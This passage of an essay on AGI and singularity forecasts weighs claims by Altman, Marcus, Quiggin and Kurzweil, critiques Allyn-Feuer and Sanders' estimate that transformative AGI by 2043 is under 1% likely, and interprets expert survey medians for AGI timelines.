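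According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Sam Altman said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus replied that chief executives make outlandish claims as part of the job, that Musk had been saying the same as Altman for years, and that Altman's earlier essay on the singularity never defined it. He added that nobody knows what the word means. But if nobody knows what it means, Marcus can't know that the singularity hasn't happened. He would have done better to choose a definition and show that the facts don't meet it.

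The University of Sydney article does this, arguing that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Five weeks after the article appeared, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game as it plays. The claim about learning is still correct if learning means permanently changing the network, which normally stays fixed while people use it.

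### Quiggin's reprinted review

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, has changed his case less than any of the other critics here. On 19 October 2026 he published the post "The Singularity has been postponed", which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He had reprinted it once before, in *Singularity review repost* (2012), where he remarked that the review was seven years old but that he didn't see the need to change much.

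In *Singularity draft review*, John Quiggin (2005) describes Kurzweil's claim as a "fundamental, and almost instantaneous, change in what it means to be human". He had been harsher a week earlier in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), where he wrote that Kurzweil's book had a "high nonsense to signal ratio" and had failed to convince him on biotechnology. He was unimpressed by what biotechnology had produced in recent decades. Kurzweil said that his pills and supplements had kept his biological age at 40 for fifteen years, but Quiggin thought he looked to be in his early fifties in the jacket photograph.

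The doubts about biotechnology have held up well. Kurzweil expected a major advance against disease in the 2010s and has since predicted a later date. Medicine has had successes since 2005, such as gene editing and COVID-19 vaccines, but people still age and die at roughly the same rate as they did then.

Economic data also show little sign of a sudden break. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024, exceeding 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. These figures are evidence against the claim that his revolution was already speeding up the economy, but they are weak evidence about his forecast for 2045, and they end before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

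Artificial intelligence has changed more than any other part of the subject. In 2005 no machine could hold a sensible conversation, but by 2026 AI systems could write programs and solve research problems in mathematics. Reprinting the review unchanged was reasonable in 2012, but in 2026 it is a weak answer to anyone who thinks recent AI makes Kurzweil's forecast more likely, because the review was written before that evidence existed. The new title is also slightly unfair, because Kurzweil has postponed some of the steps towards the singularity but not the singularity itself.

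### The estimate of under 1%

Quiggin gave no probability. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave an extremely low one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a person. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it had happened:

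| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
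| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The multiplication is correct, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders challenged readers to say which numbers they would raise. To get above 10%, the probabilities of the ten steps would have to average about 79% (geometric mean), which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought required unreasonable confidence.

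Critics replied that a long list of conditions makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or around 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. People tend to forget that someone who has cleared five hurdles is probably strong enough to clear the sixth, and that there may be a way round some of them.

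Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for the first problem by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but those conditions are very hard to imagine fully. By the fifth step, the world already has cheap AI that learns faster than people and robots that can do physical work. Both would help build chip factories and power stations, so 46% looks low for that step. If a reader raises the first five numbers to 90%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 70% and leaves the other five alone, the total rises from 0.4% to about 10%.

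The other dispute is about the third step, which has the lowest number. The authors used the human brain to estimate how much computing AGI would need. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a transistor is very complicated to simulate in full physical detail, but someone who only wants to reproduce a chip's calculations can treat it as a switch. The same may be true of brain cells. Cost rises in proportion to computing, so if one estimate puts an hour of human-level work at $2,500, an estimate a thousand times lower puts it at $2.50, well under the authors' limit. Kurzweil's two estimates of the brain's computing power also differed by a factor of a thousand.

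Since 2023, progress in AI has made the first two steps look much more likely. Robots remain a serious obstacle, and Brooks expects robot hands to stay "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 also make the regulation step easier to take seriously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't seem to have published a new total, but they could update their list one step at a time, which is an advantage over forecasting only a date.

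Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a large risk by giving transformative AGI such a low probability of arriving by 2043. Suppose another forecaster gives it a 40% chance. The odds that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are the better forecasters would rise by a factor of only about 1.7 if it doesn't arrive by then, but fall by a factor of 100 if it does.

### The experts' median of 2050

Surveys of experts give later dates for AGI than the AI companies do, but they imply a probability much higher than 0.4%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median year of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events.

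These dates are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which AI lags could delay the date for years. The dates also assume that the panel will agree before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

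The institute's other finding is a reason to move the date earlier. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts were therefore too pessimistic about the part of their forecast that can be checked so far. How far they should move their 2050 date is less clear, because an AI can do much better than expected on tests and still fall short of the best accountants, editors and lawyers at their daily work. An expert who already doubted that the tests measured such work could miss every benchmark forecast and reasonably change the date very little, but should be able to name some real work that would change it if an AI did it.
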